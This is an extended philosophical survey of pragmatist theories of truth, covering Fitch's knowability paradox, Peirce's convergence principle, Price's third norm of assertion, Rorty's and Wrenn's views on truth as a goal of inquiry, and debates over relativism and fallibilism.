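| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If a statement is true, it is possible that K(that statement) | The assumption that every truth can be known |
| 2 | p, and not K(p) | Suppose that some truth, p, is never known |
| 3 | It is possible that K(p and not K(p)) | Line 2 is itself a truth, so line 1 applies to it |
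| 4 | K(p and not K(p)) | Suppose that somebody does know it |
| 5 | K(p), and K(not K(p)) | Whoever knows two things together knows each of them |
| 6 | K(p), and not K(p) | Only truths can be known, so the second part of line 5 implies "not K(p)" |
| 7 | Not K(p and not K(p)) | Line 6 is a contradiction, so the supposition in line 4 is false |
| 8 | Necessarily, not K(p and not K(p)) | Lines 4 to 7 rely only on logic and the rules for knowledge, and whatever follows from these alone is necessary |
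| 9 | It is not possible that K(p and not K(p)) | What is necessarily not so is not possible |
| 10 | No truth is never known | Line 9 contradicts line 3, so, given line 1, the supposition in line 2 is false |
| 11 | Every truth is known at some time | This restates line 10 in ordinary logic |

The proof works even when p is easy to find out. Suppose there are 31 coins in a jar, and nobody ever counts them. Anyone could count them and learn that there are 31. But nobody could learn both that there are 31 and that nobody ever knows this, because learning the first would make the second false.

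A pragmatist cannot avoid the problem by speaking of belief instead of knowledge, since similar arguments work for rational belief. Timothy Williamson calls the result an embarrassment rather than a paradox for theories that tie truth to what we can know. Other philosophers are puzzled that the modest claim that every truth can be known implies the absurd claim that every truth is known.

Some respond by changing the logic, as Wright did with questions that evidence would never settle. In intuitionistic logic, refuting the denial of a claim does not prove the claim, so line 11 does not follow from line 10. An intuitionist can say that no truth stays unknown forever without saying that every truth is known. But line 10 still implies that any statement nobody ever knows to be true is false. So if nobody ever knows that Churchill sneezed 212 times, he did not, and the same goes for every other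 number, including zero. To avoid concluding that he sneezed no number of times, an intuitionist has to deny that the total will never be known, although there is every reason to think it won't be.

Neil Tennant and Michael Dummett restrict line 1. Tennant applies it only to what he calls Cartesian statements, those that somebody could know without contradiction. The lines from 5 onwards show that "p, and not K(p)" is not Cartesian, so line 3 no longer follows. Michael Hand and Jonathan Kvanvig object that the only reason for this restriction is to avoid the paradox. Tennant replies that philosophers often restrict a principle when they clarify it. He adds that the interesting dispute with realists is about truths that are unknowable because of their subject matter, not because of a logical trick.

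Williamson tried to rebuild the paradox with a statement that Tennant's restriction allows. Suppose there is a piece of Roman pottery at a certain spot and nobody ever knows it. Then this statement is true: "There is pottery here, and if anybody ever knows that there is, the number of books on my desk is even." The second part is true because its condition is never met. If someone could know the whole statement, she would know that there was pottery, and it would follow that the number was even. By the same reasoning with "odd" in place of "even", the number would also be odd. Williamson uses "the number of books on my desk" to pick out a particular number, say 13, which could not have been even, so he gets a contradiction. Tennant answers that nobody could know a statement that implies that 13 is even, so the statement with "even" is not Cartesian. They were still arguing about this in 2010.

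Dummett applies line 1 only to basic statements, and explains the truth of compound statements by the truth of their parts. "A and B" is true if A is true and B is true, whether or not anyone could know both together. "p, and not K(p)" is compound, so line 1 does not apply to it. Tennant objects that this also excludes many compound statements that people plainly can know. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno raise another difficulty. Dummett's principle works in both directions, so a basic statement is true if it can be known. Suppose that p is basic and true but never known, and that whoever knows something also knows that she knows it. Since somebody could know p, somebody could know that K(p). If "K(p)" is also basic, then K(p) is true, which contradicts the supposition that p is never known. Dummett could reply that "K(p)" is not basic, but his definition does not settle whether it is.

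Even if one of these restrictions succeeds against Fitch's proof, it is little help with lost facts. "Churchill sneezed at noon on 3 March 1945" seems as basic as any statement, and there is no contradiction in somebody's knowing it, so neither restriction exempts it. The restrictions also make it harder to explain truth by inquiry. It may be true that there are 31 coins in the jar and that nobody ever knows this. Dummett can explain why by taking the two parts separately. Tennant needs another explanation, and the obvious one appeals to the coins and to nobody's knowing their number, not to inquiry.

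### Definition, elucidation, hinge or hope

How serious the counterexamples are depends on what kind of claim the convergence principle is. If it is part of a definition of truth, a single counterexample refutes it. Klemick thinks Peirce regarded it as true by definition. In a 1901 dictionary entry, Peirce said that the truth of the claim that Caesar crossed the Rubicon consists in the fact that the more people studied the matter, the harder they would find it not to believe the claim. By the same standard, there may be no truth about which foot Caesar put in the water first. Klemick finds this unacceptable, and says that epistemic theories allow for too little humility about what we can know, just as scepticism demands too much.

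Christopher Hookway, David Wiggins and sometimes Misak read the principle instead as a pragmatic elucidation. On Hookway's version, Peirce describes what people commit themselves to when they accept a claim as true, without giving even a necessary condition for its truth. A biographer who asserts that Churchill sneezed 212 times commits herself to expecting that inquiry will confirm her claim. If nobody asserts any number, nobody has this commitment, but there can still be a correct number. Klemick objects that Peirce explicitly said that a question on which opinion would never settle has no true answer. This objection is to Hookway's interpretation of Peirce, so a pragmatist could accept it and still prefer the elucidation.

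The elucidation raises a different problem for someone who wants a rival to the correspondence theory. Howat (2015) points out in *Hookway's Peirce on Assertion and Truth* that it is hard to compare with standard theories, which look for a property that all and only true statements have. A pragmatist who names no such property does not contradict the correspondence theorist, who can agree that anyone who calls a claim true should expect it to survive inquiry, and add that it will do so because it matches the world. The elucidation may still be informative about how people use the concept of truth, as Misak argues with her fuller account of assertion.

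Howat, in *Regulative Assumptions, Hinge Propositions and the Peircean Conception of Truth*, defends the convergence principle by comparing it to the hinge propositions in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*. Wittgenstein thought that some propositions, like the hinges on which a door turns, have to stay fixed while we question other things. He was certain that his name was L.W., but he could not have offered any evidence more certain than the claim itself. He couldn't seriously doubt it either, since then he could not have been certain of anything. Howat thinks the convergence principle has a similar status. Inquiry aims at truth, so a person who doubted that even the best inquiry would reach it would have no reason to inquire. The principle would therefore need no evidence, and nobody who inquires could reasonably reject it.

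People can reject the claim that inquiry could discover every truth and still carry on inquiring. A historian can be sure that nobody will ever learn how often Churchill sneezed and still go to the archives to find out what he said to Stalin. She needs to think only that the archives may contain an answer to her own question. Peirce noted that inquirers often have little confidence that even their own question has a settled answer. The claim that inquiry can discover some truths is a better candidate for a hinge, a commitment that inquirers cannot doubt. Klemick objects even to this, because our inability to doubt something is a psychological fact about us and gives no reason to accept it. Wittgenstein thought that justification ends in ways of acting that have no further grounds, whereas Peirce wanted a reason for inquiring.

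Klemick finds that reason in hope. On his reading, Peirce took the convergence principle as part of the meaning of "true", and inquirers hope that the question they are investigating has a true answer in that sense. Peirce denied that we can believe that such an answer exists just because inquiry requires it. He remarked that he might need $500 in the bank to cover cheques he had written, but that the need had never affected his balance. One version of the 1878 paper describes scientists as having "a cheerful hope" of reaching an answer, while the version quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as "fully persuaded".

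Peirce's main example comes from the card game whist. Each player has three cards left, and the player who leads can win the trick she needs only if the other cards lie in a certain way. She has no evidence that they do, but she sensibly plays as if they did. Klemick uses such cases to argue that beliefs and hopes answer to different kinds of reason:

1. A belief is justified only by evidence that it is true. The player's need to win is not evidence about the cards, so it does not justify her in believing that they lie as she needs.
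2. A hope requires only that we do not know the thing to be impossible. Beyond that, what chiefly makes a hope reasonable is a practical reason for wanting it to come true.
3. So a hope can be reasonable when the corresponding belief is not. Suppose someone buys one of ten tickets, at a dollar each, for a prize of a million dollars. She can reasonably hope to win, but should not believe that she will.
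4. Acting as if a hope were true needs a stronger reason than hoping. The ticket holder should not put down a deposit on a mansion before the draw. But a general who must capture a position to save his country can reasonably plan on the assumption that it can be captured, because he will not succeed otherwise and the stakes are so high.
5. Inquirers are like the general. Unless people accept that inquiry can discover some truths, they will not inquire, and then they will have no basis for acting rationally at all.
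6. They also cannot have evidence that inquiry never discovers truths, because any such evidence would itself be a truth they had discovered.
7. So it is reasonable to inquire on the assumption that some truths can be found, even without evidence for it.

Steps 1 to 3 are convincing, but Klemick may not need the comparison with the general, because people can inquire without assuming that they will succeed. A rescue team that gives itself a one-in-ten chance of finding survivors need not act as if there are any. It searches because saving lives is worth far more than the effort of searching. An inquirer can similarly treat success as a possibility worth some effort. This makes inquiry easier to justify, but a sceptic can still ask why the inquirer should give success any particular chance, or trust her estimate of the effort involved. Klemick replies in step 6 that nobody can have evidence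 that the chance is zero.

Klemick concludes, awkwardly for Peirce, that we do better without the convergence principle. The principle was supposed to defeat the sceptic by guaranteeing that inquiry would reach every truth. But it does not guarantee that there are any truths, so the sceptic can question that instead. If the practical argument answers her, the principle adds nothing, and the lost facts make it implausible. Dropping it also removes the problems of the pebble and the coins in the jar, because a person can hope to answer one question while admitting that she will never discover some other truths.

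However, the hope does not replace the principle as an account of truth. The whist player's hope gives her a reason to play a certain card, but it does not determine how the cards lie. Fennell needs the principle because he is defining truth, and he has to accept what it implies about lost facts. If he keeps only the hope, he has a good account of why people should go on inquiring, but no rival to the correspondence theory. A historian who hopes to learn how often Churchill sneezed already understands what she hopes to learn, and a correspondence theorist can share her hope.

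## Truth as a rule that speakers hold each other to

The hope of finding an answer gives people a reason to inquire, but it does not explain what truth is. Some recent pragmatists think they can do without a definition of truth. They instead describe what people do when they call a claim true, and what speakers can then demand of each other.

Cheryl Misak, one of Peirce's defenders, offers a pragmatic elucidation of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that defining truth is pointless and that it is more useful to explore how the concept connects with practice. A true belief, she says, "stands up and would continue to stand up to reasons and evidence". This sounds like Fennell's long-run account, but it describes what a speaker commits herself to when she calls a belief true, as Hookway's reading of Peirce does, rather than defining truth.

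### What an assertion commits a speaker to

Misak starts from the fact that asserting "The footbridge is safe" and asserting "It is true that the footbridge is safe" come to the same thing. We can therefore learn something about truth from what people commit themselves to when they assert a claim. An engineer who asserts that the footbridge is safe has to give reasons if asked. She also has to say what follows from her claim, for example that the bridge will hold twenty walkers, and how somebody could check it. If an inspector objects that the bolts have rusted, she has to answer him or withdraw the claim. Someone who merely wonders aloud whether the bridge is safe takes on none of these duties.

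Peirce had a similar view of assertion. Howat's *Constituting Assertion* quotes a 1908 paper in which Peirce observed that a man who wants to assert something very solemnly will go before a magistrate and swear to it. He then faces real consequences if it proves untrue. Peirce thought that every genuine assertion involves some "assuming of responsibility", even a judgment that a person makes alone. By contrast, nobody puts much trust in "I am perfectly delighted to see you", because nobody suffers for saying it falsely.

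Most of the engineer's duties concern justification. She could give good reasons, answer every objection anyone raises, and still be wrong about the bridge. Misak can say that the engineer is also committed to her claim surviving all future evidence. But nobody can check whether it will, and Misak accepts that we are "never in a position to judge whether a belief is true". That seems too strong, since we can have good grounds for calling a belief true without being certain. Still, it would help to have a way to distinguish truth from justification that speakers could use now.

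### Price's third norm

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, found one in the way speakers criticise each other. Price (2026), in *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg*, recalls first presenting the idea at a workshop with Rorty in Australia in 1999. He published it in 2003 as "Truth as Convenient Friction". His argument distinguishes three norms, or rules, for making assertions:

1. Say only what you believe.
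2. Say only what you have good enough grounds for believing.
3. Say only what is true. A speaker who breaks this rule is incorrect, however sincere she is and however good her grounds are.

Suppose that four people at different stations each tell a traveller that the next train is running.

| Why the speaker says it | Is the train running? | Norms broken |
|---|---|---|
| He wants to get rid of the traveller, and thinks the train is cancelled | Yes | First and second |
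| He believes it because he feels lucky today | Yes | Second |
| She read it on the departure board | No, because the driver has just fallen ill | Third |
| She read it on the departure board | Yes | None |

On Price's view, the woman who trusted the board when there was no train broke a rule only in the sense that she was mistaken and that this counts against her claim. She has nothing to apologise for. Similarly, a court does not punish an honest witness for identifying the wrong man, but she has to withdraw her statement once she learns that he was abroad.

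Someone who knows about the driver can fault the woman's claim as follows:

1. She says that the train is running.
2. He believes that it is not running, because he has heard that the driver is ill.
3. He also believes that she had good grounds, because the board is usually right.
4. So he judges that her claim was justified but mistaken.

He needed a belief about the train and a belief about her evidence, but not a theory of how sentences match facts. According to Price, we are ready to call a speaker mistaken simply because we are ready to assert the opposite. The third norm therefore separates truth from justification without appeal to correspondence. It also conflicts with relativism, because if two people contradict each other, at least one has broken the norm.

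Price argues that this norm matters by imagining a community that has only the first two. Its members criticise liars and people who speak without grounds. Suppose two of them have picked some mushrooms. One says the mushrooms are safe to eat, because they match a picture in her book. The other says they are poisonous, because his grandfather taught him to avoid that kind. Both are sincere and both have grounds, so neither has anything to criticise the other for, just as if they had stated different preferences. In this community, Price says, differences of opinion would "simply slide past one another", and conversation would be "a mere roll call of individual opinion". Once the speakers adopt the third norm, they have to regard one of the two as mistaken, and each has a reason to find out which. Price writes that "Truth is the grit that makes our individual opinions engage with one another."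 He has since described this as the norm's coordinative role.

These speakers would probably argue more than Price suggests. The woman does not want to poison herself, and the grandfather's warning is evidence about her mushrooms. Once she has heard it, the second norm may require her to be less confident. That gives her a reason to use his opinion as evidence, as she might use a thermometer, but no reason to correct him if he is wrong. It also gives her no reason to argue when nothing depends on the answer. Real people do argue at length about such questions, for example whether some dinosaur had feathers, and the third norm explains this better than self-interest does.

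### Did Peirce need the ideal limit?

Price agrees with Peirce that we should explain truth by its role in practice, but thinks Peirce was wrong to identify truth with what people would be justified in asserting at the ideal limit of inquiry. Suppose we teach the members of the imagined community about ideal inquiry. The woman now says that ideal inquirers would call the mushrooms safe, and the man says that they would call them poisonous. Both are still sincere and still have grounds. Price says that without the third norm, speakers would see nothing to resolve when they disagreed about justification, just as with any other disagreement, and that disagreements about ideal justification should be no exception. So the speakers would need the third norm before the idea of an ideal limit could lead them to settle anything, and if they already had that norm, they could argue about the mushrooms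 directly.

The first of two replies from Peirce's defenders is that Price has misread him. Rydenfelt (2019), in *Realism without representationalism*, points out that Peirce seems to have connected truth with an ideal limit only once, in a dictionary entry of 1901. Even there he called truth a statement's agreement with the limit, which may mean agreement with reality rather than with a final opinion. Peirce's remarks about responsibility also suggest that he already had something like the third norm, since the man who swears before the magistrate has to answer for his claim if it is untrue, not just if he lacked grounds for it. Rydenfelt mentions that Christopher Hookway has also noticed the connection between Peirce and Price's norm.

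The second reply is Albert Atkin's 2015 paper "Intellectual Hope as Convenient Friction". Atkin thinks that Peirce's hope for an answer can provide the friction that Price wants from a norm. Whether it can depends on what the inquirers hope for. A couple who want different names for their baby can hope to agree eventually without thinking that either of them is mistaken now. If the two mushroom pickers only hoped to agree, their different opinions would still create no friction in the meantime. But Peirce's inquirers hope that their question has a true answer, and anyone who hopes for this has to allow that a person who gives a different answer is wrong. Peirce's hope therefore provides friction because it includes the third norm, so Atkin's view is less of an alternative to Price's than it first appears.

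### Is truth a goal of inquiry?

Rorty denied that truth is a norm or a goal over and above justification. Wrenn (2005), in *Pragmatism, Truth, and Inquiry*, reconstructs his reasons, which run roughly as follows:

1. If something makes no difference to practice, it should make no difference to philosophy.
2. The only way to try to get true beliefs is to try to get justified ones. So a person who aims at truth will do exactly what a person who aims at justification does.
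3. To justify a belief is to satisfy the standards of some audience, and for any audience we can imagine a better-informed or more imaginative one that might reject the belief.
4. So no audience's approval could ever tell us that we had reached the truth.
5. Truth is therefore "an ever-retreating goal", which is not what common sense calls a goal.
6. So inquirers who say that they want the truth can only mean that they hope to justify their beliefs to as many and as large audiences as possible.

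Wrenn notices that step 2 does not rule out a second goal. An ancient archer might want both to hit the bull's-eye and to please the goddess Diana, who would be pleased only by bull's-eyes. If Diana exists, the archer has two goals, though he pursues both in the same way. If she does not, he has only one real goal, even if he thinks he has two. Rorty therefore also needs the claim that truth, like Diana, is not there to aim at. He took this claim from minimalism, which on Wrenn's reading denies that truth is a property of beliefs.

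Price rejects step 2. Rorty considered one person deciding what to believe now, for whom asking whether a belief is true and asking whether it is justified may well lead to the same activity. But the third norm applies between people, and a community without it would behave very differently from ours. Rorty responded by appealing to Donald Davidson, an American philosopher who argued that nobody can have beliefs without understanding that beliefs can be mistaken, and that people gain this understanding by communicating with others about a shared world. If Davidson is right, Price's imagined community may be impossible, because speakers with no notion of a mistake beyond insincerity and poor grounds would have no beliefs to exchange. Price thinks the appeal to Davidson works against Rorty. This seems right, because a norm that people need in order to have beliefs at all would surely affect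 what they do.

Wrenn answers Rorty while accepting minimalism. His main example, with characters from *The Simpsons*, is Homer's belief that the police have arrested his son Bart. If Homer's wife Marge wants to know whether this belief is justified, she asks why Homer holds it and whether he has ignored any evidence. If she wants to know whether it is true, she asks about Bart. The two investigations can have different results, since she might decide that Homer is right even though his only reason is a hallucination.

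Rorty could reply that when Marge asks about Bart, she is only asking what she would be justified in believing. Wrenn therefore turns to a person assessing her own beliefs. Suppose Marge's neighbours settle such questions by reading tea leaves. If she wants only to satisfy her community's standards, she can read the leaves and has no reason to ask whether the standards are any good. But if she wants to believe that the police have arrested Bart only if they have arrested him, she also has to ask how often reading tea leaves gives the right answer. A person who aims at truth is ready to criticise the standards as well as apply them, and this is a practical difference of the kind that Rorty said did not exist.

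Rorty usually meant the standards of a particular audience, "us educated, sophisticated, tolerant, wet liberals", who are always willing to hear the other side and would not accept tea leaves as evidence. Wrenn answers that inquirers who want to satisfy such an audience must want the truth too. For a minimalist, not caring about the truth of whether protons are larger than electrons is just not caring whether they are larger. Inquirers who did not care about this would have no reason to care whether their answer would survive the scrutiny of people who are good at telling which is larger.

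This last argument shows that the two goals go together, so Rorty could say that we need not mention truth. But he must explain what makes one audience better than another. A larger audience is not necessarily better, since its members may all have read the same false report. An audience that is better informed and more imaginative is better because it is more likely to notice if the belief is wrong. It is hard to see why anyone should try to satisfy such an audience unless she already wanted to avoid being wrong.

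Wrenn also rejects step 5. We can never be infallibly certain that we have reached a goal, but we can often have good evidence that we have. Something might still be a goal even if we could never know we had reached it. An engineer may never be able to establish that she has designed the most efficient refrigerator possible, but aiming at this keeps her looking for improvements. She might go on looking after she has succeeded, which would waste some of her time but would not mean that she had no goal.

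Another reason Rorty avoided calling truth a goal was that he thought it would mislead the public, who would take pragmatists to mean correspondence to "the intrinsic nature of things". Wrenn replies that a statement can invite bad metaphysics without implying it, and that pragmatists should explain what they mean. Explaining seems a better policy than Rorty's, particularly since telling the public that inquiry does not aim at truth is at least as likely to mislead them.

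### Is there anything to get right?

People can hold each other to a rule even when there are no facts to get right. Suppose the members of a family argue about which flavour of ice cream is best, and treat anyone who disagrees as mistaken. They follow the third norm, but this does not make it a fact that vanilla is better than chocolate. Rydenfelt suggests that we normally treat such questions differently from questions about what water is made of. Everybody could be wrong about water, but it makes little sense to say that vanilla ice cream might not be good even though everybody likes it.

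Rydenfelt's main objection is that a community can follow Price's norm without being fallibilist. A group of religious fundamentalists might criticise each other for saying what is false, but all believe that their Holy Book cannot be wrong. When two of them disagree, they think one must be mistaken and consult the book to find out which. Truth is public for them, because it is the same for every speaker, but it is not independent of everyone's opinion, because nobody may question what the book says.

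A belief that everyone shares causes the same difficulty. In a village where everybody has always thought that the earth is flat, no villager has reason to call another mistaken about it. We can say that they are all wrong, because we are ready to assert that the earth is round. But the villagers could follow all three norms without ever thinking that they might all be mistaken. Rydenfelt thinks Price's account lacks Peirce's hypothesis, adopted by people when they inquire scientifically, that there are real things whose characters do not depend on our opinions. He quotes a similar complaint from the philosopher Diana Heney, that Price accounts for our responsibilities to other speakers but not to "the way the world is". However, Rydenfelt suspects that Price would happily accept this as a description of his view.

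Rydenfelt reads Price as holding that we have no standpoint outside our ways of talking from which to ask whether they fit reality. Price can still say, as an ordinary speaker, that the safety of a bridge depends on its bolts and not on what anyone thinks of it, so there is something to get right about bridges. This is a good answer, but it relies on what we believe about bridges, not on the third norm. We follow the same norm whenever we argue about ice cream, yet we do not usually think that the best flavour is independent of what people like. The norm explains why speakers treat disagreement as a sign of error, but whether they are right to do so depends on the subject.

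A correspondence theorist can accept everything Misak and Price say about what speakers do and, as with Hookway's elucidation, add that truth requires correspondence to reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the two sides seem opposed partly because they are pursuing different projects that Richard Kirkham distinguished. Correspondence theorists want to say what it is for a statement to be true, while Misak and Price want to say what people are doing when they call it true.

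Kirkham also treated giving criteria for judging which statements are true as a separate project. Early twentieth-century critics of pragmatism argued that nobody can give such criteria without first knowing what truth is. Susan Haack replies that pragmatists would not accept a sharp distinction between defining a concept and giving criteria for applying it. The criticism is too strong in any case, and it would also be too strong as an objection to describing what speakers do. A cashier can learn which banknotes to accept, and what she owes a customer who hands her one, without knowing what makes a piece of paper money. But it still makes sense to ask what makes it money, and the cashier's skill does not answer that question. Misak and Price can likewise decline to say what truth is, but their description of assertion does not show that the correspondence theorist's answer is wrong.

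### What the truth schema already explains

Deflationists object that the norm view adds nothing to our understanding of truth. Paul Horwich, the leading defender of minimalism, thinks that we can explain every fact about truth with the schema "it is true that p if and only if p", where any statement can replace "p". Replying for the pragmatists, Howat accepts that the schema explains how we use "true" to endorse and to generalise, but denies that it tells us everything about the concept. To explain how asserting something differs from asking or wondering about it, we have to say that someone who asserts a claim presents it as true and takes responsibility for its truth. Howat argues that the schema cannot explain this use of the concept, and that Horwich's minimalism is therefore false.

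One deflationist reply is that "p" and "It is true that p" work equally well as assertions simply because they have the same content. Howat answers that content does not determine what a speaker is doing. "Pangolins eat stones" can be a zookeeper's statement, a child's surprised question or, with a comma after the first word, a command to the pangolins. So we need a separate explanation of what makes the zookeeper's remark an assertion.

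A deflationist can agree and still deny that this explanation requires more than the schema can supply. If the engineer asserts that the bridge is safe, she is responsible for its being safe, and if the zookeeper asserts that pangolins eat stones, he is responsible for their eating stones. We cannot go through every possible assertion, so we say that speakers are responsible for the truth of what they assert. This is the same use of "true" as in "Everything the Pope says is true". We can also apply Price's third norm to any single case without using the word "true". For example, someone is incorrect if she says that the train is running and it isn't. The schema alone does not imply that speakers follow such a rule, but Horwich allows us to combine it with facts about other things, and the rule is a fact about assertion.

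Howat objects to a version of this reply that relies on facts about inquiry and belief. He argues that these facts already involve truth, because to believe something is to believe that it is true. But this equivalence could equally mean that calling a belief true adds nothing to it. A small child seems able to believe there is milk in the fridge before she has any concept of truth, though Davidson would disagree.

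Robert Brandom, who takes the deflationist side here, raises a different problem for the pragmatists. Someone who says "If it is true that the bridge is unsafe, we should go home" does not commit herself to the bridge's being unsafe, so the meaning of "true" in her sentence cannot be a commitment. The word must also mean the same thing when she later asserts "It is true that the bridge is unsafe", or she could not validly conclude that they should go home. Howat replies that the word can have the same meaning in both sentences, which the schema explains, but express a commitment only when someone makes an assertion. This solves the problem but concedes most of what a deflationist wants, because the schema then gives the meaning of the word and the speaker's duties come from her having asserted something.

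The remaining dispute is about whether Price's norm belongs to the concept of truth or to the practice of assertion. The dispute matters little for distinguishing truth from justification, because deflationists can already do that without the norm.

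## Are realism and relativism the only two choices?

Fennell thinks realism leads to radical scepticism and anti-realism leads to relativism, so he presents pragmatism as a third option. Deflationists fit neither category, since they distinguish truth from justification without saying what truth consists in. If there were always more than two options, people may never have needed pragmatism to avoid choosing between realism and anti-realism.

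A false dichotomy is a pair of options wrongly presented as the only ones. For example, "Either we drive to the shop or we do without milk" is a false dichotomy if we could walk. People arguing about realism and relativism often confuse three pairs of options, each of which answers a different question.

| Question | The two usual answers | Are they the only ones? |
|---|---|---|
| What is truth? | Correspondence, or something epistemic | No, because deflationists reject both |
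| Do any truths or standards hold for everyone? | Absolutism or relativism | It depends on what "relativism" means |
| How good are our reasons for belief? | They give certainty, or they are worthless | No, because fallibilists reject both |

Every theory of truth either defines truth by justification, as epistemic theories do, or does not, as with correspondence and deflationary theories. Fennell's long-run account defines a true belief as one that stays justified, so it is an epistemic theory, not a position between the two groups. It differs from relativism by requiring a true belief to stay justified for ever, but Peirce, Putnam and Wright had already proposed epistemic theories that avoid relativism in similar ways.

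Fallibilism lies between certainty and radical scepticism, and Alston combined it with realism, Ayer with deflationism. Whether there is also a position between absolutism and relativism depends on what relativism means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines absolutism as the view that at least some truths or values in a given domain apply at all times and in all places and cultures. If relativism is the denial of this, there is no third option. But many people take relativists to hold something more, for example that no community's standards are better than any other's, and someone could reject absolutism without accepting that.

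Fennell is an absolutist about truth by the encyclopedia's definition, because on the long-run account "the earth is round" was as true for the ancients as it is for us. He could need a third position only about justification, which is the subject of most of the recent dispute.

### Does rejecting absolutes make someone a relativist?

David Bloor, who helped found the "strong programme" in the sociology of scientific knowledge, argues that absolutism and relativism exclude each other and leave no third possibility, so anyone who rejects absolutism is a relativist. According to Kusch's *Relativism in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge Revisited*, the programme's sociologists explain true and false beliefs by the same types of cause. Bloor and his colleague Barry Barnes saw no sense in calling a standard "really rational as distinct from merely locally accepted".

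Daniel Paksi offered Michael Polanyi's emergentism as a third way. Emergentists think that life and mind arise from matter but cannot be reduced to it. Paksi also argued that Bloor relies on three categories, because Bloor separates his own materialist relativism from an idealist kind that denies scientific progress. Paksi added that materialism is absolutist, so Bloor cannot consistently combine it with relativism. Bloor replied that "the only ism between relativism and absolutism is obscurantism" and that emergentism is hopelessly unclear.

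Even if emergentism is clear, it does not seem to be a third way here. It lies between materialism and idealism, which are views about what exists, whereas Bloor is discussing whether any standards hold for everyone. An emergentist could answer either way. Paksi's point about materialism is better. If Bloor thinks that everything is material regardless of what any community believes, he accepts at least one absolute truth. But he could still be a relativist about justification, and say that the reasons for materialism are good only by some communities' standards.

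In *Fallibilism versus Relativism in the Philosophy of Science*, Stump (2021) defends fallibilism as the middle position that Bloor says does not exist. To find out where fallibilists and relativists disagree, he goes through Kusch's list of nine relativist commitments. Kusch considers the first five essential to relativism and the other four merely common among relativists. In the table, a "system" is a community's standards of evidence and its methods of inquiry.

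| Commitment | What the relativist says | What Stump's fallibilist says |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | A belief is justified only relative to a system | The system provides the tests but not their results |
| Plurality | There is, or could be, more than one system | Agreed |
| Exclusiveness | Systems give opposite answers, or are too different to share any questions | This can happen, but one system may still be better |
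| Notional confrontation | Nobody can move from one system to another by rationally comparing them | This is sometimes so, but not always |
| Symmetry | We must not rank systems | We can rank them by how well they work |
| Contingency | Which system a group has is an accident of history | Agreed |
| Groundlessness | Nobody can justify their own system without circularity | No system has a foundation, but experience can count for or against it |
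| Underdetermination | The facts of nature are compatible with many systems | In principle, but the alternatives are often poor |
| Tolerance | We must tolerate other systems | Agreed, within limits that exclude, for example, false claims about vaccines |

The clearest disagreement is about ranking, and Stump's case for ranking depends on his answer about dependence. Biologists choose their questions, vocabulary and instruments, but not what they see through a microscope, which can surprise them. They can defend their trust in the microscope without circular reasoning, because that trust rests on optics, not on the biology they are testing. Stump also cites a major dispute in particle physics that ended when one side admitted it could not keep reinterpreting results that went against it.

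Some of this quarrel is about the word "relativism". Stump is a relativist by Bloor's definition, which covers anyone who rejects absolutes, but not by Boghossian's, which also requires thinking that all systems are equally valid, or by Kusch's list. Although Kusch is one of Bloor's main allies, he leaves room for the position that Bloor rules out. In a footnote that Stump quotes, Kusch says that someone who denies that any system is uniquely best, but ranks some above others, is not a full-blown relativist.

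Kim, in *Epistemic Relativism and Pragmatic Encroachment*, reaches a similar verdict on the view that whether someone knows something depends partly on practical matters, such as how much is at stake. On this view, a nurse may need better evidence to know that a bottle contains the right drug than a cleaner who only has to put it back on the shelf. Kim points out that this view, though it looks relativist, rejects the relativist's claim that nobody can compare competing systems from a neutral standpoint.

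The substantive part of the dispute is whether systems can be ranked neutrally. Kusch's footnote assumes that the ranking would be neutral, and a relativist can rank systems by her own standards. Stump therefore has to show that experience can favour one system over another without relying on standards that only one side accepts.

### Shahryari's objections

Shahram Shahryari raised two objections in 2023, and Stump answered them in 2024. The first was that fallibilism is not a third position, because absolutists and relativists can both be fallibilists. Stump replied that an absolute is supposed to be fixed. If we could be wrong about it, he argued, it could change, so it would not be an absolute.

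Shahryari seems to be right about this. Some standard of evidence could be correct for everyone even if we could be wrong about which one it is, just as two paths keep their lengths when a hiker changes her mind about which is shorter. Stump confuses a change in what we accept with a change in what is correct. Stump also says that the pragmatist rejects all absolutes, whether or not fallibilism requires this. But that alone would not satisfy Bloor, who says that people who reject all absolutes are relativists.

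The second objection was that relativists accept that experience helps to justify beliefs, but deny that it is enough to settle disputes between whole systems. Shahryari thought Stump was treating the criteria of his own "tribe" as valid for everyone, which is absolutism. Stump answered that evidence can be independent of the systems in dispute without being independent of every system. He agreed with the philosopher Harvey Siegel that avoiding relativism requires only "neutrality with respect to the issue at hand".

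Suppose one community predicts eclipses from astronomical tables and another from the behaviour of birds. Both want to know when the sky will go dark, and both can see when it does. If the tables are nearly always right and the birds nearly always wrong, people in both communities have a reason to prefer the tables, even without a standard that every possible community would accept. However, a community with no interest in predicting eclipses could ignore the result without being inconsistent.

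Stump's reply therefore works against anyone who thinks people can never rationally compare two systems, but it does not refute a relativist who says only that every comparison relies on aims or standards that someone might not share. *Critique of the Negation of Relativism by Appealing to Observation* (2025) also sides with Shahryari, concluding that observation, as Stump conceives it, is not sufficient grounds for rejecting relativism.

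Stump does better against Bloor's explanation of why scientists agree. Bloor argues that the evidence always leaves alternatives open, so social causes must explain which theory scientists choose. Stump replies that these alternatives are often only logically possible. Chemists once thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, and someone could try to revive this theory, but they would have to redescribe more than two centuries of chemistry. He adds that historical evidence leaves alternatives open too, so social explanations face the same difficulty. Kusch thinks he can explain the victory of the oxygen theory socially, but even if social causes played a part, the experiments may have played one too.

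Bloor also compared relativism to atheism and said that there is no middle way between theism and atheism. Stump objected that agnosticism is one. But an agnostic just doesn't know whether God exists, and that is not a third possibility besides his existing and not existing. Stump would be in the same position if he suspended judgement about absolutes, but in his reply to Shahryari he says flatly that there are none. He also says that pragmatists replace strict dichotomies with continua. This works for many pairs of opposites, such as bald and hairy, but there is no continuum between having no hairs and having at least one, or between there being no absolutes and there being at least one.

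### Relativism and dogmatism

Some people resist absolutism because they think it leads to dogmatism. Frápolli (2009), in *Relativism of Truth vs. Dogmatism about Truths*, calls the choice between relativism and dogmatism a false dichotomy. She distinguishes the concept of truth from truths, the particular claims it applies to. Relativism is a mistake about the concept, whereas dogmatism is the attitude of treating some particular truths as beyond question. We can therefore reject relativism and still admit that we might be wrong about any given claim.

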